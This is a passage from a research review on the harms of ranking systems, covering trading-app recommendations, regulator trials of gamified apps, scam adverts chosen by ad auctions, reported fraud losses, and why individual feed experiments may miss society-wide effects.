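= 500 × $1,000 × 0.03 ÷ 100,000 = $0.15

Each person who buys the poor fund only because of the app loses $30, while most users lose nothing. The other 10,000 buyers would have bought the fund anyway, so the app didn't cause their losses. Including them would raise the estimated loss from $0.15 to $3.15 per user, 21 times the correct figure.

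A recommendation's effect depends as much on where the extra buyers would otherwise have put their money as on how many there are. If they would have left it in a savings account that earned 2 percentage points less than the fund, the recommendation makes each of them $20 better off. Zhu and colleagues compared recommended funds only with other high-ranking funds, so they can't tell whether the list led people to start investing instead of keeping cash.

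The two studies suggest losses of very different sizes. Someone who held $1,000 of a recommended fund for 100 days would lose about 55 cents, based on the shortfall Zhu and colleagues found for the least sophisticated investors. In a typical Robinhood herding episode, someone who bought $1,000 of the stock at the end of the day would be $47 behind the market 20 trading days later.

### Regulators' experiments with trading apps

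Regulators have tested other features of trading apps by building imitation apps and randomly assigning people to different versions. Most of these features are prompts or rewards, so the trials mainly measure the effects of pressure to trade and provide little evidence about ranking.

In an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), 9,140 British participants each received only 50p of real money, displayed as 10,000 "experimental pounds", to invest in nine made-up shares and funds. For five minutes, they could trade or switch to a typing task that paid 1p for each correct answer. Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate, and each trade after the initial investment carried a 2% fee, so the best strategy was to invest everything at the start and then do the typing.

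The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, ran two trials in which participants traded with $10,000 of play money, with a small real bonus for those who finished with more. In the first (OSC 2022), 2,430 Canadians traded six stocks, listed under invented names, over seven simulated weeks with no trading fees. Some earned points for every trade, worth at most about 8 cents in total, and others saw a list of the three most-traded stocks. In the second, OSC's *Gamification Revisited*, 3,509 people traded in a similar simulation with social features such as the option to copy a successful trader.

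| Trial | Feature | Number of trades | What people traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Frequent notifications about price moves | +11% | Riskiest investments' share of trades rose by 3.5 points from 36% |
| FCA | Points and a £10 prize draw | +12% | Riskiest investments' share rose by 2 points |
| FCA | Flashing prices | No significant change | No significant change in that share |
| FCA | Leaderboard of traders | No significant change | No significant change in that share |
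| OSC, first | Points for trading | +39% | No change in diversification |
| OSC, first | List of most-traded stocks | No significant change | Listed stocks' share of value traded rose from 44% to 50% |
| OSC, second | Social feed | No significant change | 12% more trading in promoted stocks |
| OSC, second | Copy trading | No significant change | 18% more trading in promoted stocks |
| OSC, second | Numbers of others buying and selling | No significant change | No significant change |
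| OSC, second | Leaderboard of traders | −14% | Not a main outcome |

Of these features, the most-traded list most resembles a product ranking. It changed which stocks people traded without making them trade more, a pattern similar to that in the Robinhood study. Points, by contrast, made people trade more often but did not make their holdings less diversified. Gathergood and colleagues suggest that points had a smaller effect in their trial than in Ontario because their participants paid fees.

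None of the features in the FCA trial significantly changed trading returns, but the trial could hardly have detected the expected loss. Each additional trade was associated with a return 0.1 percentage points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades caused by notifications would lower returns by about 0.15 points. Returns varied so much between participants (a standard deviation of 28.6 points) that comparing groups of about 1,830 people could reliably detect only differences of about 2.6 points or more.

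Participants lost more by neglecting the typing task than by making extra trades. All four features reduced the number of correct answers, by between 8% and 25%, which cost people roughly 1p to 4p each. The extra trades caused by notifications would have cost less than a tenth of a penny. Flashing prices and the leaderboard did not significantly increase the number of trades, but they still took up time that participants could have spent earning money.

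The Ontario trials are even less informative about losses. Final balances in the first trial did not differ significantly between groups, but nobody paid fees, and everyone traded the same six stocks with the same price histories. With different stocks, following the list could have raised or lowered people's balances.

All three trials lasted a single session, and people may take more care with their savings than with play money or 50p. Studies of real brokers make it more likely that notifications matter outside the laboratory. Gathergood and colleagues cite two. Moss (2022) found that alerts about price moves of 5% increased trading on Robinhood by 25% just after people received them. Arnold, Pelster and Subrahmanyam (2022) found that notifications led customers of a large broker to trade with more leverage.

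Game-like features can also encourage safer choices. A later OSC study found modest gains in diversification, according to Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions*.

### Losses in real trading accounts

Evidence on losses of real savings comes from customer records that the FCA obtained from several British trading apps. In *Playing the market*, Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (2025) analysed seven months of trading between November 2021 and November 2022. They classed an app's use of engagement features, such as notifications, prize draws and leaderboards, as high if it had five or more and low if it had none or one.

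Customers of the high-feature apps earned significantly lower returns than customers of the low-feature apps. After adjustment for demographic differences, they were 4.8 percentage points more likely to lose more than 2% of their net income over the period. The median customer of the high-feature apps made seven times as many trades.

These differences don't show that the features caused the losses. Nearly all of the shortfall in returns came from cryptoassets and contracts for difference (bets on an asset's price changes that don't involve owning it), which only the high-feature apps in the sample offered. Cryptoasset prices also fell steeply that year, so customers who bought them through an app would have had large losses even if it had sent no notifications.

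Customers on the high-feature apps were also younger, more often male and less well off. The researchers could adjust for age, sex and income, but not for a willingness to take risks that might lead someone to choose both a high-feature app and a volatile investment. But if notifications and prize draws persuaded people to try cryptoassets, comparing only customers who held the same products would hide part of the harm. Gathergood and colleagues leave that possibility open. An app could test it by randomly turning the features off for some customers and recording what they bought as well as what they earned.

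### Gambling offers and betting videos

Loss is even easier to define in gambling than in investing, because a bet costs, on average, the stake multiplied by the operator's margin. In a hypothetical case where a bookmaker keeps an average of 8% of stakes and a free-bet offer leads a customer to stake an extra £50 of their own money, the offer adds £4 to their expected loss, whether they win or lose that week. Researchers can therefore estimate expected losses from stakes, which vary less than winnings.

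Finding out whether the offer caused the extra bets is harder, because a bookmaker has a commercial reason to send more offers to its heaviest customers, who would lose more than other people without any offers. Betting may also rise after an offer because the company timed it for a big match, when people bet more anyway. A trial would need to stop the offers for randomly chosen customers and record their bets with every operator they use, because someone who stops receiving offers from one bookmaker may move to another.

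The regulators' trials are relevant to this question but don't answer it. The prize draw in the FCA trial worked like a small lottery and increased trades by 12%, which shows that a chance of winning can encourage an activity that costs money. The OSC's 2022 report also describes trading apps that borrow from gambling, including one that gave new customers a random reward worth between $5 and $4,500, averaging about $15. The OSC expected such rewards to encourage risk-taking, partly because people gamble more readily with a windfall than with their own money, but its trial did not test them. Both examples concern promotions by trading apps, not a bookmaker's offers or a ranking.

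In the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, accounts that watched sports-betting videos soon received many more of them, but the audit could not show whether these videos cost viewers money. A re-ranking experiment could test this by hiding betting posts from some consenting users and using bank records to compare their gambling payments with those of the other participants.

In the British trading records, customers of high-feature apps were almost twice as likely as those of low-feature apps to show potentially problematic engagement, according to an experimental index partly inspired by measures of problem gambling. But Gathergood and colleagues point out that people lose money at a far higher rate in online gambling than on investment apps. A trading app may therefore leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have saved the money, but could reduce their losses if they would otherwise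 have gambled it.

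## How much do people lose to fraud that ad-ranking systems deliver?

A poor fund or an extra bet typically costs someone a small part of the money they put in, but someone who pays a fraudster usually loses the whole payment. Many frauds begin with an advert, and on large platforms a recommender system selects which adverts each person sees. Like a feed, it uses predicted responses, but it also takes into account how much the advertiser will pay.

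### How an advert wins its place

Whenever a space for an advert comes up, Facebook holds an automatic auction. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide for advertisers, gives the rule roughly as:

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the response it wants, such as a click, a sign-up or a sale. The system estimates the chance of that response for each viewer. Quality depends partly on how people react to the advert, including whether they hide it, according to Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*. Google's *The ad auction* explains that Google also combines bids with predicted clicks and quality, and removes adverts below a minimum standard.

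Suppose a shoe shop and a fake investment scheme bid for the same ad space in one person's feed. The fraudster can afford to bid more because, unlike the shop, they have no goods to pay for.

| Advert | Bid | Predicted response | Bid × prediction | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | $10 | 0.3% | 3.0¢ | +0.5¢ | 3.5¢ |
| Scam, before any click | $20 | 0.1% | 2.0¢ | −0.5¢ | 1.5¢ |
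| Scam, after one click | $20 | 0.3% | 6.0¢ | −0.5¢ | 5.5¢ |
| Scam, after one click, with bid halved | $10 | 0.3% | 3.0¢ | −0.5¢ | 2.5¢ |
| Scam, after several clicks, with bid halved | $10 | 0.5% | 5.0¢ | −0.5¢ | 4.5¢ |

At first the shoe advert wins. The person then clicks on a similar investment advert, perhaps out of curiosity, and the system triples its estimate for the scam. The scam now wins, and similar adverts from other fraudsters may win too. This can happen without the system detecting fraud, because it treats the click the same way it would treat a click on a shoe advert.

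The last two rows show what happens if the platform suspects the advertiser and counts only half of its bid. The shoe ad wins again after one click, but not after several. Such a penalty keeps the scam away from most people but still lets it reach those most likely to respond.

### What Meta's documents estimated

Internal Meta documents describe the same pattern, according to an investigation that Reuters published on 6 November 2025. They note that users who click on scam adverts are likely to see more of them because the system personalises adverts by interest. The investigation was part of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces it. The documents also contain these estimates and rules:

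- In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. This includes illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud.
- Meta's platforms showed users about 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud. These brought in about $7 billion a year.
- Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. It charged less certain cases more to win an auction, much as in the example.

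If the software's estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it rates 90% likely to be fraudulent are fraudsters. Under the 95% rule, the platform would keep all 100 to avoid banning the ten honest ones.

The $7 billion a year is Meta's income, not the victims' losses. At 15 billion showings a day, that is about an eighth of a cent per showing. Fraudsters as a group would presumably stop paying for adverts that cost more than they brought in from victims, which suggests that victims worldwide lose more than $7 billion a year. But losses could be lower, because some of the flagged adverts may have been legitimate and some fraudsters may pay with stolen cards.

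Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Reports can fall even if fraud doesn't, because people may stop reporting if they think nobody acts. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

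According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit. Meta aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

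### Courts and regulators since the investigation

Two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and in December 2025 the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it profited from scams. Meta disputes the allegations. The European Commission also sent Meta a formal request for information about scam adverts.

Meta won several early rulings in American courts in 2026. In June, a federal judge dismissed a case over fraudulent property adverts (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). A judge in California dismissed two proposed class actions over share-price manipulation schemes that had cost investors nearly $30 million (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). The California judge found that federal securities law barred the state-law claims, so the decision did not settle whether Meta's systems had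 contributed to the losses.

In another case, the Consumer Federation of America argued in July that Section 230's liability protection does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). In September, three users who said they had lost money to crypto schemes sued Meta (MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026)). The same month, Meta asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam adverts, arguing that its terms of service did not promise the "impossible task" of preventing all exposure to misleading content (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)).

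Singapore will bring Facebook, Instagram and TikTok under a new Social Media Code that covers scam adverts, Marketing-Interactive reports. Its police had already issued directives on impersonation scams to Apple, Google and Meta. In Britain, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls on Ofcom, the communications regulator, to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. UK Finance represents banks, which have to reimburse many victims and so would gain if platforms prevented more fraud.

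### Official loss figures

Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The figure was $261 million in 2020 and $1.9 billion in 2024. The 2025 total is slightly too low even as a measure of reported losses, because the FTC collected no reports during that year's government shutdown.

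Facebook accounted for $794 million of the total, WhatsApp for $425 million and Instagram for $234 million, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). Meta owns all three, so about 70% of the reported losses began on its services.

Other countries draw the boundaries differently:

- **Britain.** UK Finance found that two-thirds of authorised push payment frauds, in which criminals trick people into sending a bank transfer, began online in 2025. These cases made up just over 30% of losses of more than half a billion pounds, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). That implies at least £150 million, but "online" includes more than social media.
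- **Australia.** People told Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, that they had lost A$38.3 million in the first quarter of 2026 to scams that began online, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). Scamwatch used to record social media separately but has merged it with "internet" and "mobile", as Scamwatch's *Scam statistics* explains.
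- **Singapore.** Scams of all kinds cost S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. In the first half of 2026, an online platform was the first point of contact in 89% of cases, and messaging services alone accounted for 27.6% (Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026)).

### Under-reporting, and where a scam "began"

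Most victims never appear in such figures. The FTC cites a survey in which 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Dividing $2.1 billion by 4.8%, which gives about $44 billion, is not a sound way to estimate the true loss, because the survey counted people rather than dollars. Someone who has lost $50,000 is probably more likely to complain than someone who has lost $30 on a fake handbag.

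Totals also depend on which reports an agency collects. The Australian Scamwatch figure implies losses of roughly A$300 million a year through all types of contact. Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* (2026) reports that the National Anti-Scam Centre combined Scamwatch with four other sources and reached A$2.18 billion for 2025, about seven times as much.

Fraud reports usually rely on the victim's own account of how the fraud began. Someone who clicks a Facebook advert, pays on a fake shop's website and then argues with the seller on WhatsApp could reasonably name any of the three. The FTC lists "website or app" separately from social media, and people chose it in 31% of reports of lost money, compared with 28% for social media. Some of those website scams may have started with an advert on a social network.

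Estimates of how much fraud involves a platform can be higher than estimates of how much begins there. Meta's safety staff calculated in May 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US, which could include frauds that began with a phone call and continued on WhatsApp. Reuters also reports that a British regulator linked Meta to 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. That figure is hard to reconcile with an online share of losses of just over 30% two years later, unless the 54% is a share of cases rather than money.

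### Reported losses are not the effect of ranking

Much of the fraud on social media doesn't involve adverts. Reuters describes a former Canadian army officer who lost C$40,000 to a crypto scheme that hackers promoted from a friend's hijacked Facebook account. Meta estimated that, in December 2024, there were 22 billion scam attempts a day that didn't use paid adverts, more than the number of scam adverts. The FTC says over 40% of people who lost money to a social media scam had ordered something they saw in an advert. It also says investment scams, which cost $1.1 billion, often began with "an ad or post", so its figures don't show how much of the total loss involved adverts.

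Even a perfect count of losses to advert fraud would not measure the harm from ranking. Suppose scam adverts on a platform cost its users $100 million a year, and official statistics record the full amount. If the platform showed the same adverts equally often but to randomly chosen users, fewer of the people who saw them would respond, and the loss might be $70 million. Personalised ranking would then have added $30 million. If the platform blocked the adverts altogether, fraudsters might still take $20 million from the same people by text message, so the adverts would have added $80 million.

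Ranking could also reduce losses, because penalties for suspicious advertisers and low quality scores make scam adverts less competitive. Random delivery would remove that protection unless the platform kept it separately.

### Audits and experiments that come near

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest audit of who sees such adverts. Between November 2021 and September 2022, a browser extension recorded the adverts that 132 American Facebook users each saw over three months. The team classified 32,587 adverts by hand and checked suspected deception against the advertiser's website and reviews. They found that 1.8% were deceptive, and that 36 people received 80% of the showings of those adverts. For ordinary adverts, 80% of showings went to 60 people. Some of that difference would arise by chance, because rare adverts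 would be spread unevenly even if they were shown at random.

The advertiser chooses an eligible audience, and Facebook then chooses who in that audience sees the advert. An earlier paper, *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), found in experiments that Facebook's choice can skew the audience by itself. To isolate that effect, Ali and colleagues looked at adverts that were open to every American adult. The share of these adverts that were problematic was 7.7 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people (interval 2 to 13). Problematic adverts included clickbait and sensitive products such as loans, as well as deception.

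The age difference for deceptive adverts alone was 1.1 points and not significant. The share was 2.8 points higher for Hispanic participants, but there were only 16 of them. The skew might also come from competition instead of predicted responses, because an untargeted advert will tend to reach older people if other advertisers bid more for young people. Ali and colleagues could not see advertisers' budgets, and they did not measure whether anyone lost money.

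Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) measured fraud losses in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, but their study concerns personal data more than ad ranking. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and most users refused. They compared how fraud complaints changed in American postcodes with many and few iPhone users. Where the iPhone share was 10 percentage points higher, complaints to the US financial consumer regulator fell by 6.1% relative to other areas. They estimate that Apple's change reduced fraud losses by about $274 million a year.

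The reduction was concentrated in frauds that rely on stolen personal data, such as account takeovers, and was smaller in a broader set of complaints that included other kinds of fraud. This suggests that stolen data mattered more than ad targeting. Weaker ad personalisation could still explain part of the fall, because less tracking also gives advertising systems less information for their predictions.

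Meta has tested changes to its ad auction. Stone said that after the company started charging suspected fraudsters more, scam reports fell and advertising revenue fell slightly, but he gave no figures for either, or for victims' losses. When Taiwan and Singapore made Meta verify advertisers' identities, scam adverts there fell by up to 29% in its tests. But the system then showed the blocked adverts more often to users in other countries, and according to one internal document, the harm would move to those countries too.

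### A trial that would measure the loss

A platform could measure the effect of ranking by selecting a random half of its users and ignoring their clicks on suspected scam adverts when it chooses which adverts to show them later. Researchers would then compare the two groups' bank records, with the users' consent. These records would include losses that victims never report and losses to fraud that reached users by other routes. The platform would have to divide each suspicious advertiser's budget between the groups in advance. Otherwise money the advertiser could not spend on one group would buy more adverts for the other, as happened between countries, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit of ignoring the clicks.

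The trial would also have to be large. Suppose 1.1% of users lose money to fraud in a year under ordinary ranking, and 1.0% would if the system didn't show them extra adverts after a click. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 163,000 people in each group. Measuring the dollars lost would take even more people, because a few victims lose very large sums.

Facebook already has a much larger comparison group, the random 0.5% of users who see no adverts. Comparing their fraud losses with other users' would show how much adverts as a whole add to losses, but not how much of that comes from ranking.

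## Can experiments on individuals reveal effects on whole societies?

In nearly every trial of a social media feed, a few thousand people get a new feed while everyone else on the platform keeps the old one. A regulator who wants to change the feed for everyone needs to know the effect of changing all the feeds together, which these trials don't measure. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares the problem to an apartment building full of heavy smokers. One resident who quits still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so they benefit less than if the whole building quit. Felton uses the analogy to explain scale, not to suggest that social media is as harmful as tobacco.

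Let Y(own feed, others' feeds) be a person's outcome, such as their hostility towards the other party:

individual effect = Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)

platform-wide effect = Y(new, new) − Y(old, old)

An ordinary trial estimates the effect of changing one person's feed. This equals the effect of changing everyone's feed only if other people's feeds don't affect that person. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that on social media they generally do, and that individual trials therefore tend to understate effects on society. They identify four problems with such trials: collective outcomes, effects that don't reverse, feedback over time and spillovers.

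### Votes that spread through friends

Some outcomes depend on how people influence each other. In an experiment with 61 million American Facebook users, Bond and colleagues (2012) let people tell their friends they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

The direct effect was only about one vote for every thousand people in the experiment, so a trial with a few thousand participants would have been too small to detect it. The researchers found the larger effect by also studying participants' friends, which they could do because Facebook had records of who was connected to whom. Researchers who run trials through a browser extension usually lack this information.

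### Short breaks after years of use

The second problem is that stopping exposure may not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a study that asks long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language afterwards, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Researchers call this dependence on the past "hysteresis". The trial on X is consistent with hysteresis, since switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not.

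A short trial can miss more of an effect that fades slowly. If years of engagement ranking have made users 0.2 standard deviations more hostile to the other party, Meta's 2020 trials could detect only the part of that hostility that faded before the trials measured attitudes, after about six weeks on average.

- If the effect fades by 10% a month once the ranking stops, about 15% of it has gone after six weeks, and the trial finds 0.03 s.d.
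- If the effect halves every two weeks, seven-eighths of it has gone, and the trial finds 0.175 s.d.

Those trials excluded effects larger than about 0.06 s.d. If effects fade quickly, that rules out an accumulated effect above about 0.07 s.d. If they fade slowly, it rules out only effects above about 0.41 s.d., which is more than a third of the rise in American affective polarisation over 40 years. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that effects on attitudes usually fade quickly, which favours the lower limit. However, if people follow new accounts, as they did in the trial on X, those accounts could keep renewing the effect.

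The third problem is feedback over time, which can make a short trial get even the direction of an effect wrong. A long-term smoker who quits for two weeks becomes irritable and gains weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. A two-week trial of quitting would therefore make smoking look beneficial. On social media, the recommender system also keeps learning from its users. For example, the sleep reminders on a Chinese video app were still raising late-night use eight weeks after a one-week campaign.

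Felton adds that quitting and joining are different treatments. A typical trial takes teenagers or adults who have used social media for years and compares those who keep using it with those who stop for one to three weeks. To test whether social media has harmed teenagers, researchers would ideally compare 16-year-olds who had used it for two years with 16-year-olds who never had, a comparison that no trial of current users can make.

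### When the control group's feed leaks in

The fourth problem, spillover, occurs when one person's treatment affects someone else. A participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found in their own ranked feeds and passed on. The same happened in Meta's trial of like-minded sources, because participants' friends chose what to share after seeing the ordinary ranking. In both cases the treatment group remained partly exposed to the ranking, which makes the measured effect smaller. Felton points out that spillovers also happen offline, as when someone shows a friend a post on their phone.

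*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a trial that randomises individuals can miss. Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, tested a package of changes meant to make people share more, including a new video ranking and a rearranged sharing panel. They ran two trials of the package at the same time. In one, they randomised individual users. In the other, they sorted about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with each other, and randomised whole clusters.

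| Outcome | Individuals randomised | Clusters randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | +7.8% | +26.6% |
| People who shared at least once | +5.0% | +14.8% |
| People who sent a message | +1.9% | +5.0% |

People who receive a video often send one back, and the cluster trial captured more of these exchanges because friends were more likely to have the same version of the app. Even the 26.6% estimate may be too low, since more than half of all shares went to someone outside the sender's cluster. But sharing is unusually social, and hostility towards a political party may spread much less between friends, so researchers can't assume that trials of attitudes miss as much of the effect.

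### Posters who learn what the ranking rewards

An individual trial also holds constant what people post. If a few thousand users receive a calmer feed, a politician with a million followers who posts an insult will not notice any change in the response. If everyone received the calmer feed, insults might get less attention and the politician might post fewer of them.

In an invented example, 10% of posts on a platform are hostile before it introduces engagement ranking. The ranking favours those posts, so they make up 12% of what users see. Over several years, posters learn that hostile posts get more views, and the hostile share rises to 15% of all posts and 18% of the ranked feed. A trial that then gives some users a chronological feed would find a difference of 3 percentage points (18% against 15%), but the ranking has raised users' exposure to hostile posts by 8 points (from 10% to 18%).

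Evidence for this kind of learning comes mainly from observational studies. Frimer and colleagues (2023), cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, found that incivility among American politicians on Twitter rose by 23%, and attributed part of the rise to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. A chronological feed also has likes and reposts, so this finding doesn't show how much of the learning came from ranking. A platform could test this by changing how it ranks randomly chosen creators' posts for all their followers, then recording whether those creators change their style.

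News organisations can adapt too. Felton suggests that they may publish more negative stories because those get shared, which would affect readers who have never had a social media account. Adaptation can also reduce harm, since widespread use of social media may create demand for time-limit apps or put pressure on companies to remove dangerous material.

### Staying because everyone else does

People may also use a platform mainly because quitting on their own would cut them off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students in summer 2023 in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). The researchers first asked users how much they would need to be paid to quit TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much users would need if the other participating students at their university were asked to quit too. Finally,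 they asked whether users wanted all the participating students, including themselves, to lose access, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for that.

| Average answer, for four weeks | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit if others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
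| Users who would prefer everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

Compared with life on a campus without TikTok, the average student is $24 worse off when everyone uses it, including them. Quitting alone would leave them another $55 worse off, for a total of $79. Each student is therefore better off staying, even though the average student would prefer TikTok to disappear. Students most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still using the platform. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students placed a large positive value on keeping them, so a general dislike of technology companies or the wording of the questions can't easily explain the result.

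No mass deactivation took place. The researchers had told students that one would happen if two-thirds of their university signed up, but the panel they recruited from covered only about 7% of undergraduates at the average university in the sample. Participants in the Instagram study still put the chance at about 45%, so many probably took the question seriously. The sample is a bigger weakness, because 43% of TikTok users and 54% of Instagram users refused to take part. When asked hypothetically, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who were willing to take part. Users also varied around the averages, and the median Instagram user would have had to be paid $10 to accept everyone leaving the platform.

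The experiment concerned whole platforms, so it doesn't show whether engagement ranking makes the trap worse. But it casts doubt on the large estimates of what a platform is worth to its users, which are typically based on how much people would have to be paid to leave while everyone else stays. In a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn's team argues for regulating features that make life worse for people without an account, since these can attract users without improving the product.

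### What the sceptics can still say

Trials may understate an effect, but that doesn't show the effect is large. If ranking made no difference to hostility, trials of individuals and of an entire country would both find nothing. Multiplying the 0.03 s.d. reduction in affective polarisation from re-ranking by the ratios from the sharing and voting experiments would give 0.10 or 0.17 s.d., but those ratios are for other behaviours, and nobody has measured one for hostility.

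Interactions can also dampen effects, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. Parler, a far-right social network, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. According to Budak and colleagues, its users' total consumption of fringe material did not detectably fall, because they found it on similar sites. Trials can exaggerate benefits for the same reason. Meta's identity checks, for example, pushed scam adverts into other countries.

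The null results still show that changing one existing user's feed for a few weeks, while that person's friends keep theirs, does not have a large average effect on party hostility. This is evidence against the claim that ranked feeds rapidly turn ordinary users against their political opponents. It is also the right evidence for a person deciding whether to change their own settings.

Budak and colleagues argue more broadly against blaming platforms for society's problems. They say most people see little false or extremist material, those who see a lot usually seek it out, and critics often mistake correlation for causation. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in its news feed. On YouTube in late 2020, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels. They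 conclude that the question of social media's total effect on society is "probably unanswerable", as it is for television.

The review covers false and extremist content but leaves out other possible harms, such as those from divisive posts and social comparison. Low average exposure is also weak evidence of safety when exposure is concentrated among a few users. If ranking pushed one user in ten thousand towards violence, survey averages would barely change, but the consequences could be serious. Budak's team accepts this and wants platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers.

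Other researchers have disputed the review's conclusions. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" about misinformation and cites a commentary in *Nature* that calls misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the review uses experiments on individuals as evidence about society. They make the same criticism of Meta's like-minded trial, led by Brendan Nyhan, who also co-wrote the review.

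That criticism is fair, but anyone who claims that ranking has polarised a country still needs evidence beyond the weaknesses of trials that found little. Bak-Coleman's team suggests looking for results that agree across methods with different assumptions, and testing particular design changes instead of asking whether social media as a whole is harmful. They also argue that legal or ethical reasons can sometimes justify changing what platforms distribute without proof of a causal effect.

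### Randomising schools, towns and groups of friends

Researchers can capture many spillovers by giving everyone in a group the same feed and comparing groups. The cost is precision, because people in the same town or school resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. With m people per group, the smallest detectable effect grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A trial with 20,000 people, half of them treated, can reliably detect an effect as small as about 0.04 standard deviations if it randomises individuals. If it randomises 100 towns with 200 participants each, the smallest effect it can reliably detect depends on ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same town. That effect is about 0.07 standard deviations if ρ is 0.01 and 0.13 if ρ is 0.05. The platform-wide effect would therefore have to be roughly two to three times the individual one for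 the town trial to detect it more easily.

Adjusting for past behaviour can recover some of the lost precision. In the Kuaishou cluster trial, the 95% interval for the change in how many users were still active a week later ran from −0.32% to 0.66%. After Min and colleagues made this adjustment, the interval ran from 0.001% to 0.244%. Companies have used cluster trials for years to test product changes, but their joint studies with academics on political effects have randomised individuals.

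Schools are natural groups for studying teenagers. Felton proposes encouraging pupils who have never used social media to stay off it at some schools but not at others. Many pupils would probably ignore the advice, and they have friends at other schools, so the trial would still miss part of the effect. It would also test access to social media rather than ranking, which only a platform could change for a whole school at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to an ongoing University of Cambridge trial that uses groups to study teenagers' mental health. They also cite a Mexican study by Enríquez and colleagues (2024), which varied political adverts on Facebook between municipalities and so shows that researchers can run such trials across whole areas.

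Longer trials would help measure slow effects and feedback. A trial that began when people first joined a platform would also avoid the problem of past use. But over several years many participants would leave, and the company would change its ranking, as Meta did within three months in 2020. Even a long trial would leave posters' incentives unchanged if it treated only a small share of users.

### Simulating a feed for everyone

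Simulations can test changes that no company would allow. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled Italian political and news debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. For each user and each prominent account, such as a politician or newspaper, the model calculates:

expected retweets = posts viewed × share of those views that go to the account × chance of retweeting a post from it

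Suppose a user views 200 posts a month, 30% of them from one politician, and retweets a tenth of that politician's posts. The model predicts six retweets. If a new feed cuts the politician's share of views to 15%, the model predicts three. The ranking changes only the share of views, and the user's habits determine the chance of a retweet. The researchers estimated these quantities from each month's data and the previous month's.

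The simulated chronological feed showed users only accounts they had retweeted the previous month, in proportion to how often each account posted. When everyone had this feed, users made 1.5 fewer retweets a month on average and spread their retweets over more accounts. The audiences of different accounts also overlapped more. Modularity, which measures how far the accounts split into groups with separate audiences, fell in every run, by 0.11 on average. When only 10% of users had the chronological feed, modularity fell in 86% of runs.

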